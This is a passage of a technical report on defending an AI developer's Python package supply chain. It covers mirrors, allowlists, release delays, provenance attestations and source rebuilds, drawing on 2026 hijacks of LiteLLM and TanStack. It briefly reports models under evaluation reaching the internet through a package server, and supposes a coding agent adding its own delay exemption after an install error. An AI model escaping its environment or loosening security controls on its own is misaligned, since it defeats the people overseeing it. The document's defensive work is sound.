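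The other way is a proxy that connects on demand to PyPI and CRAN, the registry for the statistics language R. The network allows the proxy to reach only those registries' download addresses. An attacker who took over the proxy from a Tier 3 environment could install packages outside the allowlist. According to the Turing's analysis, the attacker could not send data out without also compromising the public registry, because the download addresses accept no uploads. This argument is convincing for a terabyte of weights but less so for a password or a short training trick, since even a download request carries a little information.

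The Turing later moved to the proxy. Version 3.2.0 offered Nexus, a commercial mirror product with a free edition, as an option for Tier 2, according to the project's release notes as collected by Safety CLI, a package-security company. Another set of Safety CLI's notes records that the developers had to stay on an old version of bandersnatch because newer ones did not work. Version 5.4.0, from March 2025, added commands for editing allowlists, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of data-safe-haven*. Under the current instructions, Tier 3 projects connect to PyPI through Nexus.

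The Turing gave up some isolation for a proxy that needs less maintenance and makes approved packages available immediately. That is a reasonable choice when the proxy is the environment's only contact with the internet and the expected attacker is a competent criminal. The pair of servers is worth its delays for machines that can read unreleased weights, so an AI developer could use a pair for those machines and a proxy for everyday work.

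### Approving one library

A package on an allowlist can't be installed unless everything it depends on is listed too. Data Safe Haven's *Managing allowlists* gives a small example in R, in which a project needs three packages, one for handling tables and two for connecting to databases. The allowlist that makes them installable has eight lines.

Machine-learning libraries have much longer dependency lists. vLLM is a widely used library for running language models on GPUs. depscope's *vllm* shows 92 dependencies for version 0.23.0, so approving vLLM means approving at least 93 packages. If the 92 are only the packages that vLLM itself names, the full tree is larger, because many of them have dependencies of their own. depscope also lists 89 versions of vLLM, and any new version can add a dependency. A researcher's upgrade may then fail until someone approves the new package.

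pip can work out a package's full list of dependencies and write it to a file without installing anything. The reviewer should set pip to accept only wheels, because it may otherwise run a source distribution's build program to find the package's dependencies. The list can differ between operating systems and Python versions, so the reviewer needs to generate it again for each combination that researchers use.

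At the Turing, a researcher requests a package by filling in a public form stating whether it is the most widely supported one for the purpose, what it makes possible and what risks it brings, according to Data Safe Haven's *Software approval policy*. A member of the project team decides and has to explain any refusal. The team keeps a core list of packages that come preinstalled, an extra list for particular projects and an expanded list that adds all the dependencies. Reviewers watch for misspelled names, since a typo on the allowlist would make a malicious package look official. They also consider whether someone might use a package to bring in unapproved data, because anyone can upload arbitrary files to PyPI.

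A reviewer can do little about the 92 dependencies beyond checking their names. Arenas and colleagues suggest choosing packages by properties that are easy to audit: the number of developers and users, the availability of source code and the frequency of updates. These criteria exclude most misspelled or abandoned packages, but they would have admitted LiteLLM and most of the other libraries that attackers hijacked in 2026. Attackers choose such packages because they are popular, which is also why a reviewer would approve them.

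The Turing's allowlists contain only package names, so approving a package also approves every future version, including a hijacked one. bandersnatch also accepts version numbers, and a list of exact versions would keep a hijacked release from researchers until someone approved it. But if each of the 93 packages in the vLLM example published one new version a month, reviewers would have about three to examine every day for a single library. Few teams could review that many carefully, and a quick look would have missed the malicious code in most of the 2026 attacks. A release delay, which holds back all new versions for a fixed time, takes much less work.

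A list of approved packages is still worth having because most of the malware on PyPI arrives under new names, which the list would block. A laboratory that approved 1,000 packages would exclude more than 99.8 per cent of the names on PyPI.

The Turing's policy rates the risk from outside packages as low, partly because its environments are isolated and access to them is tightly controlled. An AI developer that adopts the same procedure can't assume the risk is equally low if its researchers work on internet-connected machines.

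### Defending the mirror itself

A mirror connects to both the internet and the protected machines, which run whatever packages it supplies. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under evaluation had reached the internet through its internal package server. An attacker could also use the mirror to send malicious packages to every researcher at once.

Using separate hosts for fetching and serving, as the Turing does, deals with the first danger. This arrangement also works with tools other than bandersnatch. For example, velodex can download a chosen set of packages on a connected network, and staff can then carry the data to a server with no connection at all. The serving host never has a legitimate reason to open an outside connection, so any attempt should raise an alarm.

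The two servers provide less protection against malicious packages coming in. The external server can push files to the internal one, so an attacker who takes it over from the internet can push altered packages. Installers can detect the change if they compare each file's hash with one that the laboratory recorded earlier from another source. A hash from the mirror itself is not reliable evidence, because whoever altered the file could alter the hash too. Provenance attestations offer a further check on where a file came from.

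Researchers' accounts should be able to download from the mirror but not upload to it. If they could upload, self-spreading malware, like the malware in the TanStack attack, could move through the laboratory's internal packages, which colleagues trust more than public ones. The laboratory can reserve publishing for a build service that releases internal packages after a second person approves the change.

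Many mirrors require a login, and Astral suggests using environment variables to keep passwords out of project files. The LiteLLM malware of March 2026 collected environment variables, so the laboratory should assume that a mirror credential will eventually be stolen. The damage stays small if each workspace has its own short-lived token that can only read packages and doesn't work on any other system. If all 200 researchers shared one password, the laboratory couldn't tell which machine had leaked it, and changing it would interrupt everyone.

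Nexus creates an initial administrator password when it first starts, and the Turing's tool immediately replaces it with one the operator has chosen. Arenas and colleagues also advise separate accounts for changing the cloud infrastructure and for administering the systems that run on it. With separate accounts, an attacker who stole the mirror password would not be able to rewrite the network rules that confine the mirror.

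The mirror also needs fast security updates, which are awkward to install on a serving host that cannot reach the internet. The team can instead build a new machine image elsewhere, test it and swap it in, which also removes anything an intruder has left on the old machine. If the packages sit on a separate disk, the swap takes minutes because the team doesn't have to copy terabytes again.

#### Logs and withdrawn packages

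A good log records which machine downloaded which version and when, and is stored on a separate system so an intruder on the mirror cannot edit it. Suppose the notional laboratory had received the malicious LiteLLM releases in March, and about 21 environments among its 200 researchers were infected. Searching the log for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 would show which machines to isolate. Without a log, the team would have to inspect every machine while the attackers were already using the stolen keys. The log would miss installations that bypassed the mirror and copies passed directly between machines.

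When a mirror holds a malicious version of a package, the team has to remove that version. PyPI now publishes a status for each project (active, archived or quarantined) for mirrors and installers to read automatically. A mirror that checks this status every few minutes can stop supplying a quarantined project before the security team hears about the problem. The mirror should also check for stored files that are no longer on PyPI, because a quarantine can end once PyPI has deleted the malicious files.

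A sensible compromise is to block every vanished file immediately and let a person decide whether to restore it. Deleting all such files automatically would be simplest, and bandersnatch has a setting for it, as a configuration file from OpenDev shows, but authors also withdraw harmless versions that a researcher may need to repeat an old experiment. The University of Edinburgh runs mirrors of Linux software for about 1,000 machines. Its *Upstream package repository mirroring* reports that public repositories typically remove old versions as soon as a security update appears, before the university is ready to install it.

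### When the mirror fails

An early Python Enhancement Proposal, a design document for the language, called for mirrors because PyPI could be a single point of failure. An organisation that sends all installations through one internal server creates another. If that server stops, running jobs continue, but nobody can install anything new. Workspaces that install their packages at the start of each session may not start properly, so an early-morning outage could leave most of the laboratory unable to work.

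Letting installers fall back to PyPI during a mirror outage would again let in packages like the false lab-evals, though a team under pressure will be tempted by the quick fix. It would also give an attacker a reason to crash the mirror, since installers would then bypass its checks.

Running a second host with the same packages is safer than relying on one. Of the tools that the Python Packaging User Guide lists, devpi supports replication and automatic switching to a spare server. Arenas and colleagues recommend preinstalling PyTorch and TensorFlow because they are troublesome to set up. Preinstalling them also lets researchers do a good deal of work while the mirror is down.

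The security team may also have to restrict the mirror. After its July incident, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure settings while it waited for patches, which it acknowledged slowed research. A spare server running the same software would not help in that situation, because it would have the same flaw. A laboratory should decide in advance who can order such a restriction and which packages will remain available.

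### Effects along the intrusion chain

Most of a mirror's protection comes at delivery, the first step of the chain. An allowlist keeps out misspelled names and packages that nobody has reviewed. If the mirror is the only index and reserves the laboratory's internal names, it also stops the technique that put the false torchtriton on users' machines. If a laboratory had already approved Ultralytics, LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning or agent-framework by name, these measures would not have stopped their hijacked releases. The mirror would also have needed to delay new versions or require approval for each one.

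The mirror can't directly control what a malicious package does once it has been downloaded. A copy of LiteLLM 1.82.8 from the mirror would have searched for the same keys as one from PyPI, and its startup file would have run just as often. The mirror's log can shorten the cleanup, but attackers may use a stolen key within minutes.

The mirror's indirect effect may be more valuable. When packages come from inside the network, research machines need far fewer internet connections, and the organisation can block the rest without stopping work. Arenas and colleagues consider malicious packages a low risk in their environments for this reason. The LiteLLM malware of March 2026 sent stolen credentials to an ordinary web address, which a machine that could reach only the mirror could not have contacted.

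## Choosing how long to hold back new releases

An allowlist of package names lets in every new version of an approved package, including hijacked ones. A release delay, also called a cooldown or minimum release age, keeps out many hijacked versions by refusing any version that has been public for less than a set time. If the delay is long enough, somebody will notice a malicious release and the registry will remove it before anyone at the laboratory can install it.

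*Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026), by the code-scanning company Semgrep, illustrates the rule with an invented case. A project uses LiteLLM 1.80.2 and accepts newer versions. Version 1.80.6 is three weeks old, and a malicious version 1.80.8 came out yesterday. An ordinary upgrade installs 1.80.8, while an upgrade with a one-week delay installs 1.80.6, even if nobody on the project has recognised 1.80.8 as malicious.

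### What a delay prevents

Suppose that r installations an hour take the newest version of a package, and that a malicious version stays available for w hours. Without a delay, about r × w machines install it. With a delay of D hours, no machine can install the version until it is D hours old. That leaves w − D hours in which machines can install it, or none if the registry has already removed it. The expected number of infected machines is therefore

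r × max(0, w − D).

The LiteLLM release of October 2026 stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 43 minutes, according to the times Jensen and Wang give, so w is 1.72 hours. As before, each of the hypothetical laboratory's 200 researchers fetches the newest LiteLLM once a day, with the fetches spread evenly over the day, so r is 200 ÷ 24, or 8.33 fetches an hour.

No delay: 8.33 × 1.72 ≈ 14 machines

One day: 8.33 × max(0, 1.72 − 24) = 0 machines

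Seven days: 8.33 × max(0, 1.72 − 168) = 0 machines

Even a two-hour delay would have been enough in this case. A longer delay helps only against malicious releases that stay available longer, as the next table shows for the same laboratory. The figures do not rise above 200 because after the first day the same machines reinstall LiteLLM.

| Exposure window | Infected with no delay | Infected with a one-day delay | Infected with a seven-day delay |
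|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 43 min | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 days | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 5 weeks | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A delay D that is longer than the exposure window prevents every infection. If the malicious version stays available for at least a day after the delay ends, all 200 machines are still infected, only later. A delay can therefore reduce the number of successful attacks without reducing the number of machines each one infects, and its value depends on how many attacks last longer than D.

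Preventing the installation matters a lot because attackers use stolen credentials quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the October attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload. A laboratory that heard about the attack when PyPI froze the release would have had less than three hours to find its infected machines and replace their keys.

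### How long malicious releases survive

The best-known evidence comes from *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, a blog post that the security engineer William Woodruff published in November 2025. According to *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026), Woodruff looked at ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025, including those on Ultralytics and the JavaScript library chalk. Eight had exposure windows of less than a week, so a seven-day delay would have blocked them. A 14-day delay would have blocked all but one of the ten. Woodruff estimated that delays reduce exposure by 80 to 90 per cent.

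Woodruff also called the ten cases a "very small sample". insanitybit (2025) quotes and disputes that passage in *on dependency cooldowns*. Ten cases can show that short windows are common, but only roughly how common. Even if Woodruff had drawn them at random from all attacks, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share with windows under a week would run from 44 to 97 per cent.

He chose them for their prominence instead, which probably makes delays look more effective than they are. Prominent attacks tend to involve popular packages, which more people watch, and the sample again leaves out undiscovered attacks. It also mixes different kinds of software. The tj-actions attack involved a component for GitHub Actions and the Kong attack involved a container image, so a delay set in pip would have stopped neither.

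A second list gives a similar result. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (Dreizler, 2026), a talk about Semgrep's use of delays, gives approximate windows for ten attacks between 2024 and 2026.

| Delay | Attacks blocked, out of ten | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 2, with windows of about a day |
| 3 days | 7 | 1, with a window of about three days |
| 7 days | 8 | None |
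| 21 days | 8 | None |

The two attacks that lasted longer than 21 days were the xz backdoor, at five weeks, and polyfill.io, at four months. Websites loaded the polyfill.io script from a web address, so no package manager could have delayed it. Dreizler uses LiteLLM's own figure for the length of the March attack, which is probably too low, but a one-day delay also covers the longer window in PyPI's records. Dreizler's list doesn't independently confirm Woodruff's, because at least four attacks appear in both.

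Larger measurements are hard to find. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, most of which a delay could have filtered out. That is twice as many cases, chosen in much the same way. GitHub's database of security advisories would be a better starting point, since it gained more than 6,500 entries for malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, but GitHub doesn't say how long those packages stayed available.

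For an AI developer, the attackers' motives matter as much as the sample size. Most of the listed attacks stole credentials or cryptocurrency from as many victims as possible, which tends to get noticed. Someone who wants one company's model weights can publish code that stays inactive until it detects that company's network. Such an attack would resemble the xz backdoor more than the chalk compromise. The xz backdoor took years to prepare, and no practical delay would have stopped it.

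Seven days is a sensible default on this evidence. It would have blocked every 2026 attack in Dreizler's list with days to spare, and neither sample suggests much benefit from waiting longer. GitHub chose a shorter delay of three days for its own update service. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) treats 12 hours as an aggressive lower bound, while noting that the usual advice is a week. A delay of 14 days or more could be reasonable for machines that can read unreleased weights, because they run a smaller and more stable set of packages than a researcher's workspace.

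### Settings in each package manager

Most major installers gained a delay setting between September 2025 and spring 2026. The versions below come from *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026), and the date for pip comes from Willison (2026).

| Installer | Language | Setting | First version with a rolling delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm | JavaScript | minimumReleaseAge | 10.16, September 2025 |
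| Yarn | JavaScript | npmMinimalAgeGate | 4.10.0, September 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript | min-release-age | 11.10.0, February 2026 |
| uv | Python | exclude-newer | 0.9.17, December 2025 |
| pip | Python | uploaded-prior-to | 26.1, April 2026 |
| Poetry | Python | solver.min-release-age | 2.4.0, 2026 |

A rolling delay excludes releases from the most recent week, or whatever period the user has chosen. Some tools also accept a fixed date and ignore everything published after it. This makes an installation repeatable, but somebody has to keep moving the date forward or the project stops receiving updates. pip 26.0 offered only fixed dates.

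The settings are easy to get wrong. Nesbitt counted at least 14 names for the same feature, and the units vary. Seven days is 7 in npm's configuration and 10080 in pnpm's, which counts minutes, so a researcher who copies the 7 into a pnpm project gets a seven-minute delay. Conda has no delay setting yet, but Mamba, a compatible replacement, added one in August 2026.

pip and uv apply no delay until someone sets one. Built-in delays are more common in tools that update software automatically. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, now waits three days by default. Snyk, a security company, imposes 21 days on its automatic upgrades and gives users no way to change that. The code editor VS Code waits two hours before it updates an extension, but a fresh installation or a click on the update button skips the wait. None of these defaults affects a researcher,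 or a coding agent, who types an installation command.

### Two devices at OpenAI

OpenAI had decided to hold back new releases before the TanStack attack of May 2026 but had not finished rolling out the setting. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that OpenAI sped up several controls after an earlier hijack of Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. These included a package manager configuration with minimumReleaseAge. OpenAI was introducing the controls in phases, and the malware was installed on two employees' devices that did not yet have the configuration that would have prevented the download.

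The malware reached some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could open and stole a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had used them, or that the attacker had reached its production systems or intellectual property. But the repositories contained the certificates that prove OpenAI's apps are genuine, so the company replaced those certificates and told all Mac users to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June. It also isolated the affected systems, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

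A per-machine setting protects only the machines that have it. If the notional laboratory configured 99 per cent of its researchers' computers, two would remain unprotected, and either would be enough for an attacker.

Semgrep's account suggests why such rollouts are slow. Its engineer began in late March 2026, found that each project needed its own configuration and a recent enough version of uv, and returned a couple of months later to finish the remaining projects. One change took a service down for a few minutes. Tools that a developer installs outside any project also need a separate environment variable, because a project's configuration doesn't cover them.

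### Enforcing the delay at the mirror

The laboratory can apply the delay to everyone at once by setting it on the internal package mirror.

1. A researcher's installer asks the mirror which versions of LiteLLM exist.
2. The mirror looks up when each file was uploaded to PyPI and leaves out any file less than seven days old.
3. The installer picks the newest version that remains.

When the mirror itself holds back new releases, the delay works with any installer, however old. A community-run server for Ruby packages, gem.coop, already does this. According to Nesbitt, users who add "/cooldown" to the server's address receive only packages that are at least 48 hours old. For a mirror that handles several languages, the open-source library git-pkgs/cooldown can apply the same rule to PyPI, npm, Conda and six other kinds of package.

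The mirror should check each file's upload time, because the files of one release can arrive at different times. It should also refuse direct requests for files that are too new, since an installer with a file's exact address can download it without consulting the list of versions.

Weekly synchronisation is not a substitute for a seven-day delay, because a server that copies PyPI every Sunday at noon will include a version uploaded at 11:59. A malicious version that is available for 103 minutes has only about a 1 per cent chance of being copied, but if it is, the mirror may keep supplying it until the following Sunday.

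A delay set on individual machines still helps when a laptop is away from the mirror, but it and the mirror's delay can interfere with each other. uv needs to know when a package was uploaded, so a mirror that omits upload times forces users to exempt its packages from uv's delay. Semgrep warns about a newer uv feature that exempts a whole package index. Semgrep uses the feature for its internal package server so that colleagues can install each other's work immediately. At a laboratory whose mirror supplies both internal and public packages, the same setting would switch off uv's delay for both.

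Each route around the Python mirror needs its own delay. In October, LiteLLM's container images carried labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", which always point to a recent image. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that these labels still led to malicious images for almost an hour after PyPI froze the package. For software from a Git repository, the mirror must also count the delay from the right date. Nesbitt found that Dependabot calculates the age of a GitHub Actions component from the date of its underlying code change, so a component released yesterday from 100-day-old code passes a seven-day check.

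### Objections to waiting

#### Security fixes arrive late

Delaying new releases also delays fixes for flaws that attackers already know about. This is the drawback insanitybit emphasises, and Schneider (2026) ignores it when describing a seven-day delay as a zero-cost policy in *Dependency cooldowns*. One reader of Brockmeier's article added that language models can quickly work out from a published fix how to exploit the original flaw. Another replied that most reported flaws don't matter in any given setup, because other parts of the system already block them.

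How long to hold back a release depends on the machine. A public website that runs a flawed web framework may need the fix within hours. A research workspace that accepts no connections from the internet is harder for attackers to reach, so many fixes can wait a week. The exceptions are fixes to code that handles outside material, such as the libraries that open downloaded datasets and models, and the laboratory needs a quick way to let those fixes through.

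#### Attackers can wait too

An attacker who knows that the laboratory waits seven days can publish code that stays inactive for eight. Datadog expects patient attackers to do this as more organizations adopt delays. insanitybit makes the more general point that Woodruff's cases can't show how attackers would behave if victims updated slowly, because they happened when victims updated quickly.

An attacker who postpones the malicious code until after the delay must also hide it, because the file is public the whole time and security companies can examine it without waiting for it to run. This is harder than the quick theft in most of the 2026 attacks. A delay can therefore do only so much against a skilled attacker, but it is still worth using against unskilled ones.

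A delay also screens versions only by age. Arrange Act Assert, a software blog, recommends combining the delay with a lookup in OSV, a public database of flaws and malicious packages, so that the installer refuses a known malicious version however old it is. A mirror can run the same lookup for every request. The lookup adds little overhead and catches versions identified as malicious after the delay has ended.

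#### Others have to install first

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues that people who wait rely on others to be hacked in their place, and that if everyone waited, nobody would be left to raise the alarm. According to Brockmeier, Woodruff answers that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which make money by finding malware quickly. He also thinks it's unrealistic to expect everyone to wait.

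The 2026 attacks mostly support Woodruff. Security companies or outside researchers reported the hijacks of PyTorch Lightning, TanStack and agent-framework within a day. The March attack on LiteLLM fits Paterson's description better, because the people who found it had installed the package and seen a machine crash. There is little sign so far that early users are disappearing. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release, and Martin cites a count by Wiz showing that users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM release about 49,000 times in October.

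Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds every new release for a few days while scanners, volunteers and the package's own maintainers look at it. The maintainers would get notice of each coming release, so they could spot one they hadn't made. Woodruff agrees that this would be better but doubts that registries can take instant publication away from developers who are used to it. When Brockmeier wrote in April 2026, PyPI and similar registries had announced no plans for a queue.

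A mirror with a release delay works like an upload queue for one organisation. An AI developer could use the waiting time to run held releases on an isolated machine with fake credentials and report anything suspicious to PyPI, contributing to the detection it relies on. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* recommends releasing each package as soon as a scanner classifies it as safe. Sonatype sells a product that does this. The approach gives up the main advantage of a fixed delay, which is that the developer does not have to trust any single scanner.

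### Exemptions for urgent fixes

Every delay needs exemptions, and attackers can exploit them. In a simple method insanitybit describes, the attacker publishes a malicious version and then obtains a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw, for the version before it. Companies that exempt security fixes will be the first to install the malicious version. Brockmeier's readers disagreed about how likely this is. One pointed out that anybody can get a CVE issued, and another that a CVE draws attention to a release the attacker wants to keep quiet.

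Automatic exemptions make the trick easier. Dependabot's security updates skip its own three-day delay and override any delay the project has set in pnpm or Yarn. VS Code exempts extensions from trusted publishers, including Microsoft and GitHub. That would be a poor rule for Python packages, since the malicious agent-framework releases came from Microsoft's official PyPI account in November 2026. Security teams would be most inclined to exempt popular packages, which are also the ones attackers most want to hijack.

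Semgrep lets its developers exempt packages themselves, because it sees the delay as a safe default rather than a strict rule. That seems reasonable for a software company, but it is too loose for an AI developer whose researchers' accounts can reach model weights, since a coding agent that meets an installation error could add the exemption on its own. Whoever runs the mirror should decide on exemptions, and should have someone available to do so at short notice.

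Exempting a package by name turns off the delay for all its future versions, and people tend to forget to remove the exemption. Semgrep's configuration avoids this problem for one recently installed package by permitting only versions uploaded before 24 August 2026. Cargo, the installer for the Rust language, is testing a stricter design with no exemption list. A developer who wants a new version early must request it by its exact number, and the project's files record the choice.

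A mirror could combine these ideas in a short procedure for urgent fixes.

1. The reviewer confirms the flaw from a source that the package's publisher does not control. Release notes are not enough, because a hijacker can write them.
2. The reviewer checks whether the laboratory's machines are exposed to the flaw. Switching off the affected feature for a week may be safer than installing new code.
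3. The reviewer compares the new files with the previous version. A security fix is often a few lines long, so a new startup file or a block of unreadable code should stop the process.
4. The mirror admits that exact version, identified by the hashes of its files, and continues to delay all others.

The comparison in the third step would have exposed the startup file in October's LiteLLM release.

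## Verifying a package's origin and rebuilding it from source

A release delay works only if somebody else notices the malicious version in time. The laboratory can also check packages itself, either by verifying which repository and workflow a file came from or by ignoring the published file and compiling the package from the project's public source code. Checking the origin would probably not have stopped either of the LiteLLM hijacks or the TanStack attack of 2026. Rebuilding would probably have stopped all three, because the malicious code was never in the projects' own repositories, but it takes much more work.

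### How a Python package gets an attestation

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source repository and build process produced a package file. PyPI has published attestations since 2024, and *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024) defines their format. For a project that releases through GitHub Actions, the process has six steps.

1. A maintainer registers the project's repository and release workflow with PyPI. This is Trusted Publishing, and it lets the workflow upload releases without a stored password or token.
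2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived identity token that contains the names of the repository, the workflow file and the branch.
3. The workflow creates a new signing key and presents the token to Fulcio, a free public certificate authority that belongs to the Sigstore project. Fulcio returns a certificate that Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes as binding the short-lived key to the machine's identity.
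4. The workflow writes a statement containing the package's filename and its SHA-256 hash, then signs it. An entry in a public log records when this happened.
5. The workflow uploads the package and the attestation together. PyPI rejects the upload if the attestation fails verification. According to PyPI's *Attestation internals*, the signer should be the same Trusted Publisher that published the package.
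6. PyPI publishes the attestation next to the file, where a mirror can download it.

Maintainers do not have to keep a private key safe for years. PyPI's older PGP signatures depended on such keys. PyPI stopped accepting these signatures in May 2023, after an investigation found that most of them could not be meaningfully verified.

### What a valid attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that a particular workflow in a particular repository signed exactly this file. Someone who uploads a package with a similar name or steals a PyPI token cannot attach an attestation from the real project. PyPI's *Producing attestations* explains that a person who signs on their own computer has to log in, and the signature then carries their identity instead of the workflow's.

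The attestation does not prove that the code is safe or that anyone reviewed it. It may not prove that the workflow built the file, either. In a GitHub thread that woodruffw started, another project member pointed out that PyPI's standard publishing action signs whatever it uploads, including files that the workflow downloaded from elsewhere. Users still have to trust PyPI, because, as Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge, a dishonest registry could leave attestations out.

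An attestation's value also depends on the service that ran the build. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades build services in three levels.

- Level 1: the build produces a record of how it made the package, but the record may be unsigned and easy to fake.
- Level 2: a hosted service runs the build and signs the record, so an outsider cannot forge one in the project's name.
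- Level 3: the service also keeps builds from influencing each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the code it is building.

SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, where users have to trust every developer who can influence the build. At Level 3 they trust the build service instead. A GitHub project can reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow in place of its own, but its users then depend on whoever controls the shared workflow.

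### An admission rule for the mirror

*PEP 740* leaves each user to decide which attestations to accept. Accepting any valid attestation would be a mistake. An attacker who took over a project's PyPI account could register a repository of their own and receive perfectly valid attestations from it. The mirror therefore needs a record of where each approved package normally comes from, and it can apply this rule to every new file:

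1. If the file has an attestation, the signature must be valid, and the filename and hash in it must match the file.
2. The repository must be the one on record. A program should compare the names character by character, because people overlook a missing hyphen.
3. The workflow file and branch must also match the record.
4. If the last version that the mirror admitted had an attestation, the new version must have one too.
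5. A package that has never had attestations skips these checks. The mirror labels it as unattested and relies on the release delay.

A file that fails verification goes on hold until a person has looked at it. Files from legitimate projects will sometimes fail, for example after the project renames a workflow or moves to another repository. The reviewer should confirm the change with the maintainers directly and not rely on the release notes.

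Pulp, an open-source package server, can copy attestations from PyPI along with the packages if the operator turns this on, and the pypi-attestations library can verify them. PyPI's *A library to convert between Sigstore Bundles and PEP-740 Attestation objects* recommends using the library's Python functions for this and describes its command-line tool as mainly for experiments. The laboratory still has to write its own code for the record-keeping and the fourth check.

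### Three hijacks the rule would have admitted

#### LiteLLM, March 2026

The March upload was made with a stolen token, outside LiteLLM's release process. Attestations should expose this kind of attack, because the malicious files could not have carried an attestation from LiteLLM's workflow.

But the earlier, genuine versions probably had no attestations either. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a report on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, lists Trusted Publishing among the measures LiteLLM introduced after the March attack, and PyPI's automatic attestations were not available without it. The mirror would have had no attestations to compare and would have admitted the malicious versions as unattested, like the earlier ones.

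The fourth check works better when a project already has attestations. Ultralytics had them when it was attacked in December 2024, and *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* (Martin-Jones) credits them with helping responders audit the attack. The first two malicious versions came from the real release workflow, so the check would have admitted them. The attacker published the other two with a leftover token, presumably without attestations, so the mirror would have held them back. The Axios hijack of 2026 seems to have been similar. *Last week I told you to check provenance* (AutoDoc, 2026) reports that the malicious versions had no provenance, while genuine Axios releases did. AutoDoc is an anonymous blog, so its account deserves some caution.

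#### TanStack, May 2026

All 84 malicious TanStack versions had valid attestations. According to SLSA, these listed the correct builder (GitHub's hosted service), repository (TanStack/router) and workflow (release.yml on the main branch). The attacker's code was running inside the genuine release workflow, so every check in the rule would have passed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* (2026) reports that TanStack's maintainer, Tanner Linsley, called it the first documented npm worm with a valid certificate of authenticity.

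Several reports described these attestations as Level 3. SLSA disputes this because Level 3 forbids a build from planting files in a cache that another build uses or reaching the platform's signing secrets, and the attacker did both. SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but its argument is sound. Isolated builds would have blocked the poisoned cache, but a mirror operator can't change how TanStack builds its packages. An attestation that looks like Level 3 may also come from a service that doesn't meet the requirements.

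The mirror could have caught the TanStack versions by looking up the workflow runs that published them. Both runs had failed because the malware broke TanStack's tests. According to SLSA, standard verification tools don't check this. With a seven-day release delay, every run will have finished long before a version is due for release, so the check adds almost no delay. It works only for projects whose runs are public. The mirror should treat a missing run as a failed one, because an intruder can delete the records. In October the LiteLLM intruder deleted those of the release runs about 14 minutes after publishing, according to the timeline in The Hacker News.

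#### LiteLLM, October 2026

The October release came from Berri-AI/litellm, a look-alike of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. The release would probably still have passed a check on the expected repository.

By then, LiteLLM ran its releases from a separate repository. The intruder changed the source address there, and the genuine release workflow fetched, built and published the malicious code. A PyPI attestation identifies the workflow that published a package, so it would have contained the name of LiteLLM's own release repository. The look-alike's name would not have appeared where the rule checks for it.

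It is unclear whether the release had a PyPI attestation. LiteLLM wrote that its pipeline had signed the release, but it may have meant the container images, which it signs separately. Either way, the normal pipeline produced the release, so it probably had the same kind of attestation as the previous version, or none if that version had none.

SLSA also defines a fuller attestation, which can record a build's source as well as the workflow that ran it. If LiteLLM had published one, the mirror could have checked the source address and found the extra hyphen. SLSA's newer Source Track adds evidence about each code change, such as whether the repository's review requirements were in force. Such records for the release repository should have shown the bypassed approval that Jensen and Wang describe. Level 3 isolation would not have helped, because an isolated service would still have built the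 malicious source.

### How many packages have attestations

Willison reported in November 2024 that roughly 20,000 packages could produce attestations of their origin by default with their next release. That is less than 3 per cent of the roughly 736,000 packages on PyPI in March 2026. This share probably understates current use because the first figure is older, but some of the 20,000 packages may not have had a release since.

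A package published through Trusted Publishing doesn't necessarily have attestations. At launch, only projects that released from GitHub Actions, using both Trusted Publishing and the standard publishing action, got attestations automatically (PyPI, 2024). The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to publish Python packages with digital attestations* warns that uv's publishing command supports Trusted Publishing but doesn't create attestations on its own.

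None of these figures separates out machine-learning packages. Popular packages don't always use Trusted Publishing, and LiteLLM had millions of weekly installations before it adopted it. An AI developer would learn more from the share of packages on its own allowlist that have attestations. Trail of Bits built a public tracker that checks the 360 most downloaded packages for attestations by requesting each one's index page from PyPI. A short script could do the same for a laboratory's 1,000 approved packages, and the security team could run it separately for the packages on machines that can read model weights.

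Refusing all unattested packages would be impractical even if most projects had attestations. If 90 per cent of the 93 packages needed for vLLM had them, the laboratory would still need about nine exceptions for that one library.

### Rebuilding from public source code

A source rebuild avoids the publisher's build system. The laboratory, or a company it trusts, compiles the source code from the project's repository on its own machines and puts the result on the mirror, so researchers never install the file that the project uploaded to PyPI.

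This would have worked in all three cases, because the malicious code was in neither project's repository and an independent rebuilder doesn't use TanStack's build cache. The rebuilder has to keep its own record of the correct repository, because a link supplied with the release could point to a look-alike repository.

Several organisations already rebuild packages from source. Linux distributions such as Debian compile their own packages, and the volunteer project conda-forge compiles many Python libraries. Google's OSS Rebuild project, which started in 2025, rebuilds packages from public registries and publishes evidence of whether the results match the originals. The security company Chainguard sells access to Python libraries that it has built from source. A laboratory that buys rebuilt packages depends heavily on the seller's release pipeline instead of on thousands of separate ones.

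#### Comparing a rebuild with the original

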